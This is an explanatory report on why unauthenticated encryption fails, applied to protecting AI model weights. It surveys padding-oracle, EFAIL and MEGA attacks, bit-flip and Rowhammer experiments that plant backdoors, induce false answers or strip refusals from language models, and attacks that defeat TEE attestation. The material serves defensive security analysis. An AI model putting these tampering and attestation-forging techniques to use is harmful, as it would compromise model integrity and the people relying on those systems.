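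These times come from one Linux kernel that skipped a check specified in the IPsec architecture document. Implementers were told to confirm, after decryption, that a packet matched local policy, which would have stopped the attacks. But that instruction was in a different document from the encryption protocol and came with no explanation of its purpose. Paterson and Yau ran only limited experiments on other implementations, and they knew that several vendors already tried to disable encryption-only configurations.

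The popular defence that a higher-level protocol can supply the integrity check fails, because the gateway forwards the packet or sends the error message before the packet reaches the computer that would make the check. The standard's next version still permitted encryption alone, partly because a higher layer might authenticate the data. The practical response was better. *Lost in translation* (Paterson and Yau, 2006) reports that the UK's infrastructure-security centre published an advisory and vendors issued new recommendations to customers.

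### Error messages that reveal plaintext

CBC encrypts whole blocks, so the sender must pad the last one. A common scheme adds n bytes, each with the value n, such as 01 or 02 02. The receiver decrypts the message, checks that the padding has this form, and removes it. Designers let the receiver report bad padding like any other formatting error.

Vaudenay's 2002 paper *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed that an attacker can decrypt messages if the receiver reports whether their padding is valid. To decrypt a ciphertext block Y, the attacker sends the receiver a chosen block R followed by Y. The receiver decrypts Y with the block cipher, XORs the result with R, and checks the padding. The attacker tries different values for the last byte of R until the receiver accepts the padding, which almost always means that the XORed result ends in 01.

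Suppose the receiver accepts when the last byte of R is 5B in hexadecimal. The last byte before the XOR must have been 5B ⊕ 01 = 5A. If the block before Y in the original message ended in 3F, the original plaintext byte was 5A ⊕ 3F = 65, which is the letter "e". The attacker then aims for the ending 02 02 to find the byte before it, and continues backward through the block in the same way. Each byte takes 128 attempts on average, or 1,024 for an eight-byte block. Cryptographers call a receiver that reveals whether the padding is valid a padding oracle.

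How well the attack works depends on what a protocol does after an error:

| Protocol | Response to bad padding | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WTLS, a version of TLS for mobile phones | Sends an unencrypted warning and may continue the session | The attacker can decrypt whole messages |
| TLS 1.0 | Sends a specific error and ends the session | One wrong guess ends the attack on that session |
| IPsec | Discards the message and writes to a log | The attack works if the attacker can observe some effect of the rejection |
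| SSH2 with its authentication tag | Checks the tag, which covers the padding, first | The attack fails |

WTLS was the weakest because its designers wanted to spare phones the work of setting up new sessions. TLS did have an authentication tag, but the sender added the padding after computing the tag, so the server had to process the padding before it could check the tag.

Sending the same error message for bad padding and a bad tag didn't fully hide which fault had occurred, because a server that skipped the tag check after finding bad padding answered sooner. In February 2003 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, released versions that compute the tag even when the padding is wrong, so that both cases take nearly the same time. TLS 1.3, the current version, avoids the problem by allowing only authenticated encryption.

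Vaudenay also examined repairs that kept the old structure. A similar attack broke CBC even when it was run two or three times. A mode called HCBC had a security proof, but the proof assumed that the attacker could not see padding errors. An attacker who could see them could recover part of the secret key. Vaudenay recommended instead padding the message first, then authenticating and encrypting it, and having the receiver check authenticity before looking at the padding. Black and Urtubia's *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* (2002) extended the attack to other popular padding schemes and encryption modes, and also recommended authenticated encryption.

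### iMessage and the replaceable signature

Apple's iMessage encrypts messages between users' devices, so Apple's servers handle only ciphertext. In the version that researchers attacked in 2016, the sender's device encrypted each message with AES under a new key, encrypted that key with the recipient's RSA public key, and signed the result. It didn't add an authentication tag, so the design presumably relied on the signature to reveal any change.

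The signature showed that the signer had approved the ciphertext, but any iMessage user can sign. An attacker who obtained someone else's ciphertext could remove the signature, flip bits in the AES part, sign the altered version with their own account and send it to the original recipient. The recipient's device would verify the attacker's signature and decrypt the message. In 2001, Davis had described this signature substitution as a way to take credit for another person's message. The iMessage attacker instead wanted to see how the device reacted to the altered plaintext.

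iMessage compressed messages before encrypting them, so some changes to the ciphertext left data that the device could decompress and others did not. An attacker could tell which from the device's reaction. Garman, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Dancing on the Lip of the Volcano*, decrypted some messages in fewer than 2^18 (about 262,000) queries. An attacker could do this remotely, long after the message was sent.

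This was a serious flaw but not a general break of iMessage. The attacker first needed the ciphertexts, which normally travel inside a TLS connection to Apple. Matthew Green, one of the researchers, wrote in Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the Week* (2016) that the attack could recover attachments such as photos "under very specific circumstances".

The researchers notified Apple in November 2015, and most of the repairs arrived with iOS 9.3 in March 2016. Softpedia's *Cryptography Experts Say Apple Needs to Replace iMessage Encryption* reported that these repairs included removing compression. This eliminated the reaction that the attack relied on and kept the ciphertext format compatible with older devices. For the long term, the researchers advised replacing the encryption mechanism, according to MacRumors' *Cryptography Experts Recommend Apple Replace its iMessage Encryption* (2016).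 Apple's revised scheme also derives part of each message's key from the message and both users' public keys, so a signature from a different account no longer matches the message.

### EFAIL and encrypted email

Most of the attacks so far need a receiver that answers many times. Email seemed safe from them because mail programs don't automatically reply to each altered message. *Efail* (Black Hat, 2018), a talk abstract by the researchers who showed otherwise, suggests that this apparent safety is why people still trusted the old ciphers in S/MIME and OpenPGP, the two main email encryption standards.

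The attack in *Efail* (Poddebniak, Dresen and colleagues, 2018) needs only one decryption, because it makes the victim's email program send out the plaintext. Encrypted emails often begin with the same standard header line, so an attacker knows the contents of at least one block. In CBC mode, the attacker can change that block into any text of the same length, though this garbles the block before it. By repeating the known block and changing each copy, the attacker can build up a piece of HTML, the language of web pages, in which the garbled blocks are placed where HTML parsers ignore them.

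The inserted HTML loads an image from the attacker's server, with the rest of the email included in the image's address. When the recipient opens the altered email, their mail program decrypts it and requests the image, which sends the text to the attacker. The attack works even on emails that the attacker collected years earlier. The researchers found ways to extract text in 23 of the 35 S/MIME programs they tested and in 10 of the 28 OpenPGP programs.

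OpenPGP was better protected because its newer packet type includes an integrity check, but an attacker could convert a message to the older type without one, and some programs displayed the text even after the check failed. Signatures didn't help either, since mail programs routinely display unsigned emails.

The EFAIL researchers advised on their website retiring the old packet type and never displaying a modified message, and a draft of the OpenPGP standard adopted both changes. Authenticated encryption would not have prevented every attack, though. Some mail programs failed to separate trusted from untrusted content and joined an attacker's unencrypted HTML to the decrypted text of a separate section, as if they were one document. The encrypted section was unaltered, so it would have passed any integrity check.

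### MEGA and the encrypted key store

MEGA, a cloud storage service with more than 250 million users, promised that even its own staff could not read customers' files. The customer's software encrypts each file before upload. It also encrypts the user's private RSA key and file keys under a master key, and MEGA's servers store the encrypted keys. The design assumed that encrypting the keys was enough to protect them from the server.

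*MEGA: Malleable Encryption Goes Awry* (Backendal, Haller and Paterson, 2022) describes five attacks on the cloud storage service MEGA that its own server could carry out against users. MEGA's software encrypted users' keys with AES in ECB mode, which encrypts each block independently and adds no authentication tag. The server could therefore alter one part of a user's encrypted private key and leave the rest intact. At the next login, the user's software would use the damaged key to decrypt a value from the server and send the result back. Each result revealed a little about the original key, and after 512 logins the server could reconstruct it. In a second attack, the server could use the private key to decrypt the user's other keys, and then the files.

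Two further attacks let the server place files of its choice in a user's storage. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Ways to Break the Encryption of 'MEGA' Cloud Storage Service*, which quotes the researchers, these files passed every authenticity check in the user's software. The user would have no cryptographic way to show that they had not uploaded the files.

Anyone familiar with the earlier cases could have spotted the weakness. In slides about the project, Haller (2023) gives one week for finding bad practices, such as ECB and the missing authentication, and three months for turning them into attacks.

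MEGA kept the key encryption and added quick sanity checks on the decrypted private key, which blocked the published attacks. Within a year, *Caveat Implementor! Key Recovery Attacks on MEGA* (Albrecht, Haller and colleagues, 2023) broke this repair with only slightly more effort. The new attacks exploited differences between the errors that arose during and after these checks, which in effect gave attackers something like a padding oracle. An authentication tag on the encrypted keys, checked before decryption, would have given the same error for every alteration.

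### Why the mistake recurred

Garbled output can alert a person to tampering, but in these cases software received the output and either ignored the garbage or reacted in a way that helped the attacker. A mail program skips over the nonsense and displays the HTML. A network gateway silently drops a packet with a bad header and waits for the next, so the attacker can try again.

Perry Metzger recalled, in a message quoted in Bellovin's *Monoculture* (2003), that IPsec's designers at first left authentication optional because they hadn't understood its role. In later slides on the protocol's history, Bellovin describes their cryptographic knowledge as "somewhat limited". They knew about the attacks on unauthenticated encryption by 1998, when the revised standard cited them but still left authentication optional. An administrator who wants confidentiality and sees a setting called "encryption"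 will reasonably choose it without adding authentication.

Compatibility caused the most lasting damage. Borisov and colleagues blamed a respected rule of network engineering, to be liberal in what one accepts. If every receiver must accept the weakest permitted format, an attacker can always use it, however careful the sender is. WEP receivers had to accept repeated IVs, and OpenPGP programs accepted packets that had no integrity check. MEGA held about 1,000 petabytes of data under its old design, so its preference for a small patch is understandable, but the patch failed.

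Theoretical attacks also persuaded few people to accept these drawbacks. Ten years passed between Bellovin's warning and the working Linux attacks, which Paterson and Yau wrote explicitly to convince users who had not been persuaded by theory. For AI deployments, the absence of a public attack on encrypted weights is likewise weak evidence that a design is sound.

### Questions for an AI deployment

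Protocol attacks that alter data work almost unchanged against stored weights, because an attacker with access to the storage can flip bits, splice blocks or swap signatures in a model file just as in a packet. Attacks that read data are harder to use against stored weights, because they usually need a receiver that responds thousands of times. A padding oracle attack would need about 2,048 attempts to reveal one AES block, which holds eight bfloat16 weights. If the attacker gets one attempt each time a server loads its model, and it loads weekly, that would take 39 years. An API that gives customers encrypted session data and accepts it back would be a much better target, because a customer can keep sending altered versions.

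The operator of the relay in the company's API path can rewrite the plaintext directly, so altering ciphertext is only an analogy for what the operator can do. The relay is more like the IPsec gateway, an intermediate machine that acts on plaintext before the final recipient can check anything.

| Failure | Question to ask | How close is the parallel? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WEP's checksum had no key | Is the checksum keyed or signed, or does its reference value come from somewhere the attacker cannot write? | Close: an attacker can recompute a plain hash stored beside a model |
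| IPsec allowed encryption alone | Can any server be set to load weights without checking a tag or signature? | Close: one permissive setting removes the protection |
| IPsec gateways acted on packets before the integrity check | Does any software use decrypted weights or API text before verification finishes? | Close for running altered weights; an analogy for leaking them |
| Padding errors revealed plaintext | Do all altered inputs produce the same error, and does someone notice repeated failures? | An analogy for weights loaded occasionally; close for an API that accepts encrypted data from customers |
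| iMessage accepted the attacker's signature | Is the signer fixed in advance, or will any valid signature do? | Close for replacing a model; an analogy for decrypting one |
| OpenPGP programs accepted the old packet type | Does the loader refuse older or unencrypted formats? | Close: this is a downgrade |
| EFAIL's altered emails sent out their own text | Can the software that handles decrypted data contact outside servers? | An analogy: weights are numbers, though code shipped with a model could do the same |
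| MEGA's server altered encrypted keys | Are encrypted keys authenticated, and tied to one model and version? | Close for a host that stores both keys and weights; an analogy for the 512-login attack, which needs repeated answers from the user's software |

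## Experiments on models whose stored weights are altered

Since at least 2019, researchers have altered models' weights and run the results to test whether an attacker who flips bits can do more than break a model in a way that someone will soon notice. Most of them have in mind an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program accesses certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Rowhammer changes weights in a running server's memory, after decryption. But a model with the same altered weights gives the same answers whether the change happened in memory or in a file, so these experiments are also relevant to stored models.

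### Random flips and chosen flips

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) simulated an attack on ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 8-bit integer weights take up 93 million bits. Flipping 13 carefully chosen bits reduced its accuracy on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories, from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing. Flipping 100 random bits reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

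Random flips do little here partly because of the number format. An 8-bit integer has a fixed range, so a single flip moves the weight by at most about half of that range. Floating-point weights have no such limit. When Rakin and colleagues flipped the highest exponent bit (bit 14 in the earlier bfloat16 example) of one randomly picked floating-point weight, ResNet-18 stopped working altogether. An attacker who only wants to break a floating-point model therefore hardly needs to choose which weight to alter.

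However, Rakin and colleagues used the exact weights and a sample of input images to find their 13 bits, and someone who holds only the encrypted file has neither.

### What a few flips do to a language model

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) looked for single bit flips that keep the altered weight within the range of values already in its layer. Such a flip avoids the infinities and runtime errors that an exponent flip can cause, and a check for unusually large weights would miss it. They tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on a sentiment recognition test. In bfloat16, one flip was enough to push accuracy below chance in all 14 combinations of model and test. When they allowed flips only in 8-bit weights, one was enough in 11 of the 14 combinations, and the other three took between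 three and seven.

These are the best results from three runs each, and the researchers flipped the bits in software. Qwen3-14B's score on MMLU fell from 77% to 0%, although guessing would score 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in the expected form. The altered weight looked normal, but anyone who read the output would have noticed a problem.

Other attacks leave the output usable. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) tried to change a model's answers to two questions, about the first US president and the world's highest mountain, without changing its other answers. With 3 to 14 bit flips, they made both the bfloat16 and 8-bit versions of three models, of 8 to 14 billion parameters, give false answers such as John Adams and Mount Chimborazo. One flip was enough to make Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison as the first president.

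The altered 8-bit Qwen3-8B still solved 81% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, but its general knowledge seems to have suffered. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the three altered 8-bit models scored 19 to 25 points below the same models after 50 flips from an older attack, PrisonBreak. The damage was worse when the false answer was arbitrary. Making Qwen3-8B answer with the invented pair "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 flips and lowered its maths score to 60%.

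PrisonBreak is arguably more worrying. Guo and colleagues report that fewer than 25 of its bit flips can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. In their comparison, Qwen3-8B still scored 72% on GSM8K after 50 such flips. A user who asks only ordinary questions might not notice anything wrong.

Flips can also make a model more expensive to run. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token (a word or part of one) to a few of many sub-networks called experts. They altered the routing so that models carried on generating when they should have stopped, which matters to customers who pay by the token. Here are their results for classifying news articles, with output capped at 1,024 tokens:

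| Model | Average increase in output length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2,510% | 83.8% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 556% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 46,400% | 81.0% | 16.0% |

The percentages are large partly because the normal answer is very short. Altering Mixtral required about 111 bit flips, three for each of 37 experts. The change to GPT-OSS would barely show up in an accuracy test, although a person reading the output would notice the repetition. DeepSeek, by contrast, produced nonsense on some tasks. Lin and colleagues state that they did not flip the bits on a live system.

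In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) flipped bits in models stored as GGUF, a format that packs a language model into one file. Bit flips in the header or metadata stopped the model from working. Flipping a single chosen bit in the weights of Qwen and DeepSeek models led to false statements, poor reasoning or harmful text. For the flips chosen to produce harmful text, a panel of AI agents judged that 91.2% of samples got past the model's safety training. But average accuracy in that group was 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips, so the models that produced harmful text had mostly stopped working.

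Yan and colleagues also claim to have flipped a bit remotely using Rowhammer in as little as 31.7 seconds, at 464.3 attacks per second. This claim warrants caution. By "remotely" they mean that the attacker already has access to the victim's machine and can run a program on it. If the attack rate counts memory accesses, it comes to about 30 in each 64-millisecond refresh interval, whereas Rowhammer normally takes thousands.

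### How much depends on the memory chip

An attacker using Rowhammer can't freely choose which bits to flip. Each memory module has its own pattern of weak cells, and hammering one row often flips other bits as well. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ROBBIN* that earlier Rowhammer backdoors ignored these constraints, and that their published success typically reflects one favourable result on one device.

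Roy and colleagues tested this on three DDR4 modules from different manufacturers. One module had flippable bits in 7% of its memory pages, another in 37% and the third in 61%. OneFlip, an earlier attack designed to flip a single bit in a 32-bit floating-point model, worked well against the small image classifier ResNet-20 on the least vulnerable module. On the most vulnerable one, the abundance of weak cells led to unintended flips, which reduced the backdoor's success to 66.7% and the model's ordinary accuracy to 64.2%. Roy and colleagues had a reason to find fault with OneFlip because they were comparing it with their own attack, but they used the same memory profiles and trigger for both.

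Their own attack first maps the module's weak cells and accounts for every resulting flip. They used it to plant backdoors in ResNet-20 and a larger classifier, VGG-16, on all three modules. When a small patch appeared in the corner of a picture, the altered classifiers gave the attacker's chosen label about 90% of the time. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed above 83%, compared with 90% to 94% for the unaltered models.

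The 90% figure overstates the effect of the flips. The patch alone, with no weights altered, fooled the 32-bit version of ResNet-20 49% of the time and the 8-bit version 62% of the time. The flips therefore added roughly 30 to 40 points, which is still a real backdoor. The result covers only image classifiers, and Roy and colleagues leave language models to future work.

A backdoor of this kind disappears when the server reloads the model, because the bit flips exist only in memory. An auditor who loads a new copy from disk will therefore find nothing wrong. If an attacker alters the stored file instead, the altered weights return at every restart.

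### Attackers who cannot read the weights

In all the experiments so far, the attacker could read the weights. Encryption is supposed to prevent that, so the attacks most relevant to an encrypted model are those that work without reading the weights.

*Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who knows the victim model's architecture but not its weights or data. The attacker uses public test questions to choose which bits to flip in a public model with the same architecture, then flips the bits at the same positions in the victim. In tests on 4-bit models, one flip lowered Llama 2 7B's MMLU score from 39.5% to 23.5%, and 24 flips lowered Mistral 7B's from 56.9% to 22.9%. Both final scores are close to what guessing would achieve.

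Almalky and colleagues claim that their attack doesn't need the victim's weights, and argue that the same positions remain vulnerable after fine-tuning, but they didn't test this on a separately fine-tuned model. They measured the damage on the public models themselves, using a range of benchmarks, so the experiment shows that one set of flips harms a model across many tasks but not how well the flips carry over to weights the attacker has never seen. Even so, when a company adapts a public model, an attacker can use the public weights as a starting point.

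The best evidence comes from *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026), in which the attacker doesn't have the model's weights, related public weights or test data. The attack exploits a side effect of quantisation, which means storing weights in fewer bits. Developers quantise most of a model but usually keep a few small components at higher precision, because they take up little space and errors in them are harmful. In the four language models tested, the quantised weights held over 99.96% of the bits, so a random flip almost always hits one of them and has little effect. A flip in one of the higher-precision components often does serious harm, whatever value is stored there, so the attacker only needs to know where these components are.

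The four language models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. Up to 64 simulated flips spread over all the parameters reduced a model to guessing on MMLU in at most 12.5% of runs. Confining the flips to the small components raised this to at least 81.5%, and the typical successful run needed no more than 24 flips. Six smaller image and speech classifiers were at least as fragile, with at least 89.8% of runs succeeding within 32 flips.

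Abumandour and colleagues also attacked the six classifiers during training, which is a good test of whether an attacker can succeed without knowing the weights' values. Up to 40% of the 8-bit weights changed over 50 rounds of training. Four of the classifiers still fell to chance accuracy in every run, and the other two did so in 92% and 44% of runs.

They then used Rowhammer on a real desktop computer. The median attack lowered all four language models' MMLU scores from between 56% and 63% to 25%, with about 65 flips each time the victim loaded its model. Roy and colleagues' warning applies here too, because this was a single machine, but it applies less strongly because an attacker who can use any flip in a component depends less on where a chip's weak cells are. In simulations with very few weak cells, the attack still broke classifiers in up to 84% of runs, while three older attacks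 that rely on chosen bits never succeeded.

"Without knowledge of the weights" still leaves a good deal for the attacker to know or have:

| Attack | What the attacker must know or have | How the researchers flipped bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rakin and colleagues | The exact weights and sample inputs | Simulation |
| Guo and colleagues, SBFA | The exact weights and sample inputs | Software |
| Guo and colleagues, TFL | The exact weights, the target questions and other test data | Software, with a Rowhammer set-up on older DDR3 memory |
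| Lin and colleagues | The exact weights and sample text | Software |
| Yan and colleagues | The model file and test prompts | Altered files; they also claim remote Rowhammer |
| Roy and colleagues | The exact weights and a map of the module's weak cells | Rowhammer on three DDR4 modules |
| Almalky and colleagues | A public model of the same architecture, public test questions and the exact location of each bit | Software |
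| Abumandour and colleagues | The architecture, including the shape of every component, a program running on the victim's machine and memory with weak cells | Simulation, and Rowhammer on one desktop |

The attacker in the last row can only wreck a model. The false answers, missing refusals and backdoors all came from attackers who had the weights. Almalky and colleagues steered some models towards answering "C" in a multiple-choice test, but to do so they also gave the attacker the test questions.

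### From altered memory to an encrypted file

All of these experiments altered unencrypted weights, so applying their results to an encrypted file is an inference. The ciphertext arithmetic shows which weights the server will load after a given change, and the experiments show how models with similar weights behave. Whether an attacker can find the right place to change in a real encrypted model remains untested, as does whether the serving software would load and run the result without reporting an error.

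An attacker may not find it hard to locate which part of the encrypted file to alter. Counter mode preserves the length and order of the data, so if the company kept the file layout of a public model, the attacker can work out where each component is. Compressing or rearranging the file would make this harder.

Unlike an attacker using Rowhammer, one who can write to a counter-mode file and knows where the target bits are can flip exactly those bits, and as many as they like. They also don't need a program on the victim's machine or a memory chip with weak cells. Abumandour and colleagues' simulated results assume that every chosen flip succeeds, so they fit this case better than the hardware results do. The simulations suggest that an attacker who knows the architecture could ruin a quantised model without reading any weights. Planting a particular false answer would be harder, because the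 attacker would have to choose the flips on the public base model and hope that they also worked on the company's version, which nobody in these studies tried.

Random corruption is closer to what the attacker can do to a file encrypted with XTS, where any change garbles a whole 128-bit block. Garbling a block flips 64 of its bits on average, as many as in the longest random runs by Abumandour and colleagues. Those runs seldom lowered a quantised language model's accuracy to chance. The comparison is rough because the garbled bits are next to each other, but it suggests that one garbled block in a quantised model could easily go unnoticed. In a bfloat16 model, the block would almost certainly contain an abnormally large weight, and the damage would probably be obvious. The attacker could not control the result in either case.

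An attacker who replaces the whole file isn't limited to a handful of bit flips. They can train a substitute that answers fluently and contains a backdoor, and test it before anyone loads it. The limits found in the bit-flip experiments, such as the loss of factual recall, don't apply. But the attacker needs a server that will accept the substitute, for example because it also loads unencrypted files, and enough knowledge of the original to imitate it.

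Banerjee and Aarne's view that direct edits are easy to detect holds up fairly well for flipped bits, if someone reruns the validation tests. Those tests would catch a collapsed model at once, and probably the backdoored ResNet-20, which lost about five points of accuracy. They could easily miss GPT-OSS's longer answers if they measured only accuracy, and a well-made substitute model might pass them all. Checking an authentication tag or signature before loading would detect any of these changes to the file, however small the effect on the model's behaviour. But neither protects the decrypted weights in memory, where Rowhammer flips bits.

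## Attacks on encrypted memory and hardware attestation

Whoever administers an ordinary server can copy or change the decrypted weights in its memory, along with every prompt and answer. Chip makers designed trusted execution environments (TEEs) to prevent this. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a TEE as separating the roles of the cloud provider, which runs the chip, the processor vendor, which secures it, and the customer, who controls the data. The company in the earlier example could then rent a server without trusting the staff who run it.

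Server processors offer three main TEEs. Intel's SGX, released in 2015, protects a single program, called an enclave. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, so customers can move existing software into them with few changes. In each case the processor encrypts data before writing it to the memory modules and decrypts it when reading it back. Access rules also keep out the host's software, including the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines.

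Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA has extended this protection to its GPUs. Intel's documentation notes that a GPU is not a complete TEE, because it relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor (CPU) to establish trust in it. The link between the two uses AES-256-GCM, according to Red Hat (2026), so data altered in transit fails its tag check. The attacks in this section exploit the weaker protection of the CPU's main memory.

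### How attestation releases a key

Before sending its decryption key, the company needs evidence that its own software is running inside a real TEE. Remote attestation provides this evidence in the form of a hardware-signed report. Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, describes the usual procedure, which for the company's model would go like this:

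1. The company sends the cloud host a starting image containing the loading software. The image holds no secrets, because the host can read it.
2. The host loads the image into the TEE through an interface that the vendor's hardware or firmware controls. This interface computes a hash of everything loaded, called the measurement.
3. The software in the TEE starts and generates a new key pair. The company sends it a random number.
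4. The TEE requests a report containing the measurement, the firmware versions, the security settings, the random number and the new public key. The hardware signs the report with a key that should never leave the chip.
5. The company checks the signature against the vendor's certificates. It then compares the measurement with the value expected for its own image, and checks the other fields.
6. If everything matches, the company encrypts the model's decryption key with the TEE's public key and sends it. The loading software can now decrypt the weights.

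If the server has an NVIDIA GPU, the company also checks a report from the GPU. According to ACM Queue, the GPU measures its firmware as it boots, opens a secure session with the driver inside the CPU's TEE, and produces signed measurements. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) states that the GPU releases its session keys only after both the CPU and GPU reports have passed.

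A matching measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. Attestation will accurately report the measurement of a backdoored image, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) note in *AMD SEV-SNP*. Attestation can also cover too little of the system. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of attestation: hardware, firmware, operating system kernel, and remaining software. They report that basic deployments mainly attest the hardware and firmware at launch, and that cloud customers often see little or nothing of the code actually running.

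The company's weights arrive after launch, so the launch measurement doesn't include them, and the loading software has to check their tag or signature. Attestation lets the company confirm that this software is the version it expects.

### What the processor guarantees about memory

Intel redesigned SGX for large servers in 2021, and researchers call the original version classic SGX and the redesign scalable SGX. The table follows a comparison in *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025), and the memory limits come from Wilke's thesis.

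| TEE | Confidentiality | Cryptographic integrity | Freshness | Protected memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classic SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes | At most 256 MB |
| Scalable SGX | Yes | No | No | Up to 512 GB per processor |
| TDX | Yes | Optional, with a 28-bit tag | No | No fixed limit |
| SEV-SNP | Yes | No | No | No fixed limit |

Classic SGX encrypted memory in counter mode, with a new counter value for every write and a tag on every block. An attacker might still restore an old block with its old counter and tag. To prevent this, Intel protected the counters and tags with a tree of further tags and kept the top of the tree inside the processor. The top changes after each write, so the old data no longer matches it.

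The tree slows memory access because the processor must check a path through it on every read and update the path on every write. The tags and tree took up about a quarter of the memory, and programs ran up to 14% slower. As protected memory grows, the tree gets taller and each check takes longer. The 256 MB limit can hold about 130 million bfloat16 weights, so the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would need more than 500 times as much memory. Researchers have proposed more efficient trees, but Wilke found that no manufacturer had adopted them.

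The newer designs drop the tree and use AES in XTS mode or the related XEX mode. Neither mode has a built-in defence against garbled or replayed blocks. The encryption is also deterministic. It depends only on the key, the address and random values chosen at boot, so the same 16 bytes at the same address always produce the same ciphertext until the key changes.

TDX can add a 28-bit tag to each block. A forger has a one in 268 million chance of guessing the tag, and the processor disables the memory location after one failed check. But the tags are stored in the same memory modules as the data, so an attacker can still replay an old block by restoring it together with its tag.

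### Access controls in place of cryptographic integrity

Vendors compensate for much of this with access controls. SEV-SNP keeps a table of who owns each page of memory, and the hardware checks it to block the hypervisor from writing to pages that belong to a customer's virtual machine. TDX and scalable SGX mark each 64-byte piece of memory with an ownership bit. If the host reads protected memory, it gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If it writes there, the TEE stops with an error when it next reads the damaged piece.

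Many descriptions use "integrity" to mean these checks. Asad and colleagues write that SEV-SNP detects replayed data and remapped addresses, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes TDX in much the same way. Both are broadly right about attacks by the hypervisor. But SEV-SNP's ownership check uses the address in a request, so it can't detect changes made to the contents by another route. A cryptographic tag would detect a forged value regardless of the route.

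Rowhammer is one possible way to tamper with a model in encrypted memory. Wilke knew of no published Rowhammer attack on these TEEs, but noted that the error-correcting memory in servers isn't enough to rule one out. Memory encryption would make the attack less precise, because each flipped bit would garble a whole block. The attacker could damage a model but would struggle to plant a specific backdoor.

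### Replayed and redirected memory

BadRAM gets around SEV-SNP's ownership table by making two addresses refer to the same physical memory location. When a server starts, each memory module reports its size. De Meulemeester and colleagues altered a module so that it reported more memory than it had. The extra addresses pointed to locations that already had addresses. If the host owned one address and the customer's virtual machine owned the other, the host could write to the customer's memory while passing the ownership check. The equipment cost about $10, and the attacker needed physical access to the module only once.

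Researchers defeated AMD's attestation by replaying old encrypted memory. First, the host starts the customer's genuine image and copies the encrypted measurement that AMD's security processor stores in memory. Later, the host starts an altered image containing a backdoor. The security processor measures it correctly and stores the new result, but the host overwrites that result with the old ciphertext. The security processor then signs a report containing the measurement of the genuine image.

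The customer sees a genuine AMD signature and the expected measurement, and sends the decryption key. In the researchers' test, the key unlocked the customer's disk, and the altered image passed it to the host. If the key decrypted model weights, the host could read them, change them, and encrypt them again with a valid tag.

A freshness check would have prevented this attack, because the host replayed a measurement that was valid for an earlier launch. Storing a tag next to the measurement would not have helped, since the host could have restored both. Classic SGX would have detected the replay, but the extra addresses still revealed which 64-byte pieces of memory a program was writing to. Intel's newer systems checked for duplicate addresses at startup and refused to run protected software if they found any. AMD has since added a similar startup check, and according to Asad and colleagues,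 its attestation reports now show whether the check was completed.

A startup check misses addresses that become duplicates later. De Meulemeester and colleagues had warned of this, and some of them demonstrated it in 2025 with an attack called Battering RAM. The attack uses an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module. KU Leuven says the interposer cost less than 50 euros. It behaves normally during startup and redirects addresses afterwards. According to The Hacker News (2025), attackers can use it to corrupt or replay encrypted memory on SGX and SEV-SNP systems with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel says that on SGX the attack gives arbitrary read and write access to protected memory and can expose attestation keys. The researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update could fix the problem.

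### Reading secrets from repeated ciphertext

The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks use an interposer to record the encrypted data passing between the processor and memory, without changing the memory. The attacker then looks for repeats in the recorded data.

A program might prepare a table of four values and pick one according to two secret bits. If an attacker has recorded the four ciphertexts and later sees the third one again at the same address, the attacker learns that the secret bits are 10 without breaking AES or finding its key. Programs that make digital signatures often use small tables like this to process a secret number k a few bits at a time.

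The number k is valuable because anyone who learns it can calculate the private key from a single signature. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s. If h is the hash of the signed message, d the private key and n a public constant, then:

s = (h + r·d) / k (mod n)

Everyone who sees the signature knows r, s and h. An attacker who also knows k can compute d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n).

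WireTap's researchers used second-hand electronics to extract an SGX attestation key from a machine with DDR4 memory in less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media. TEE.fail applied the idea to DDR5, the type used in newer servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*Poster: TEE.fail*, 2026) spent under $1,000 on equipment, although earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They also needed control of the host's operating system, partly because their equipment could observe only one of the server's memory channels.

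The main target on Intel machines was the provisioning certification key, which certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date. With it, they could certify their own signing keys and produce valid-looking reports for software running without any protection.

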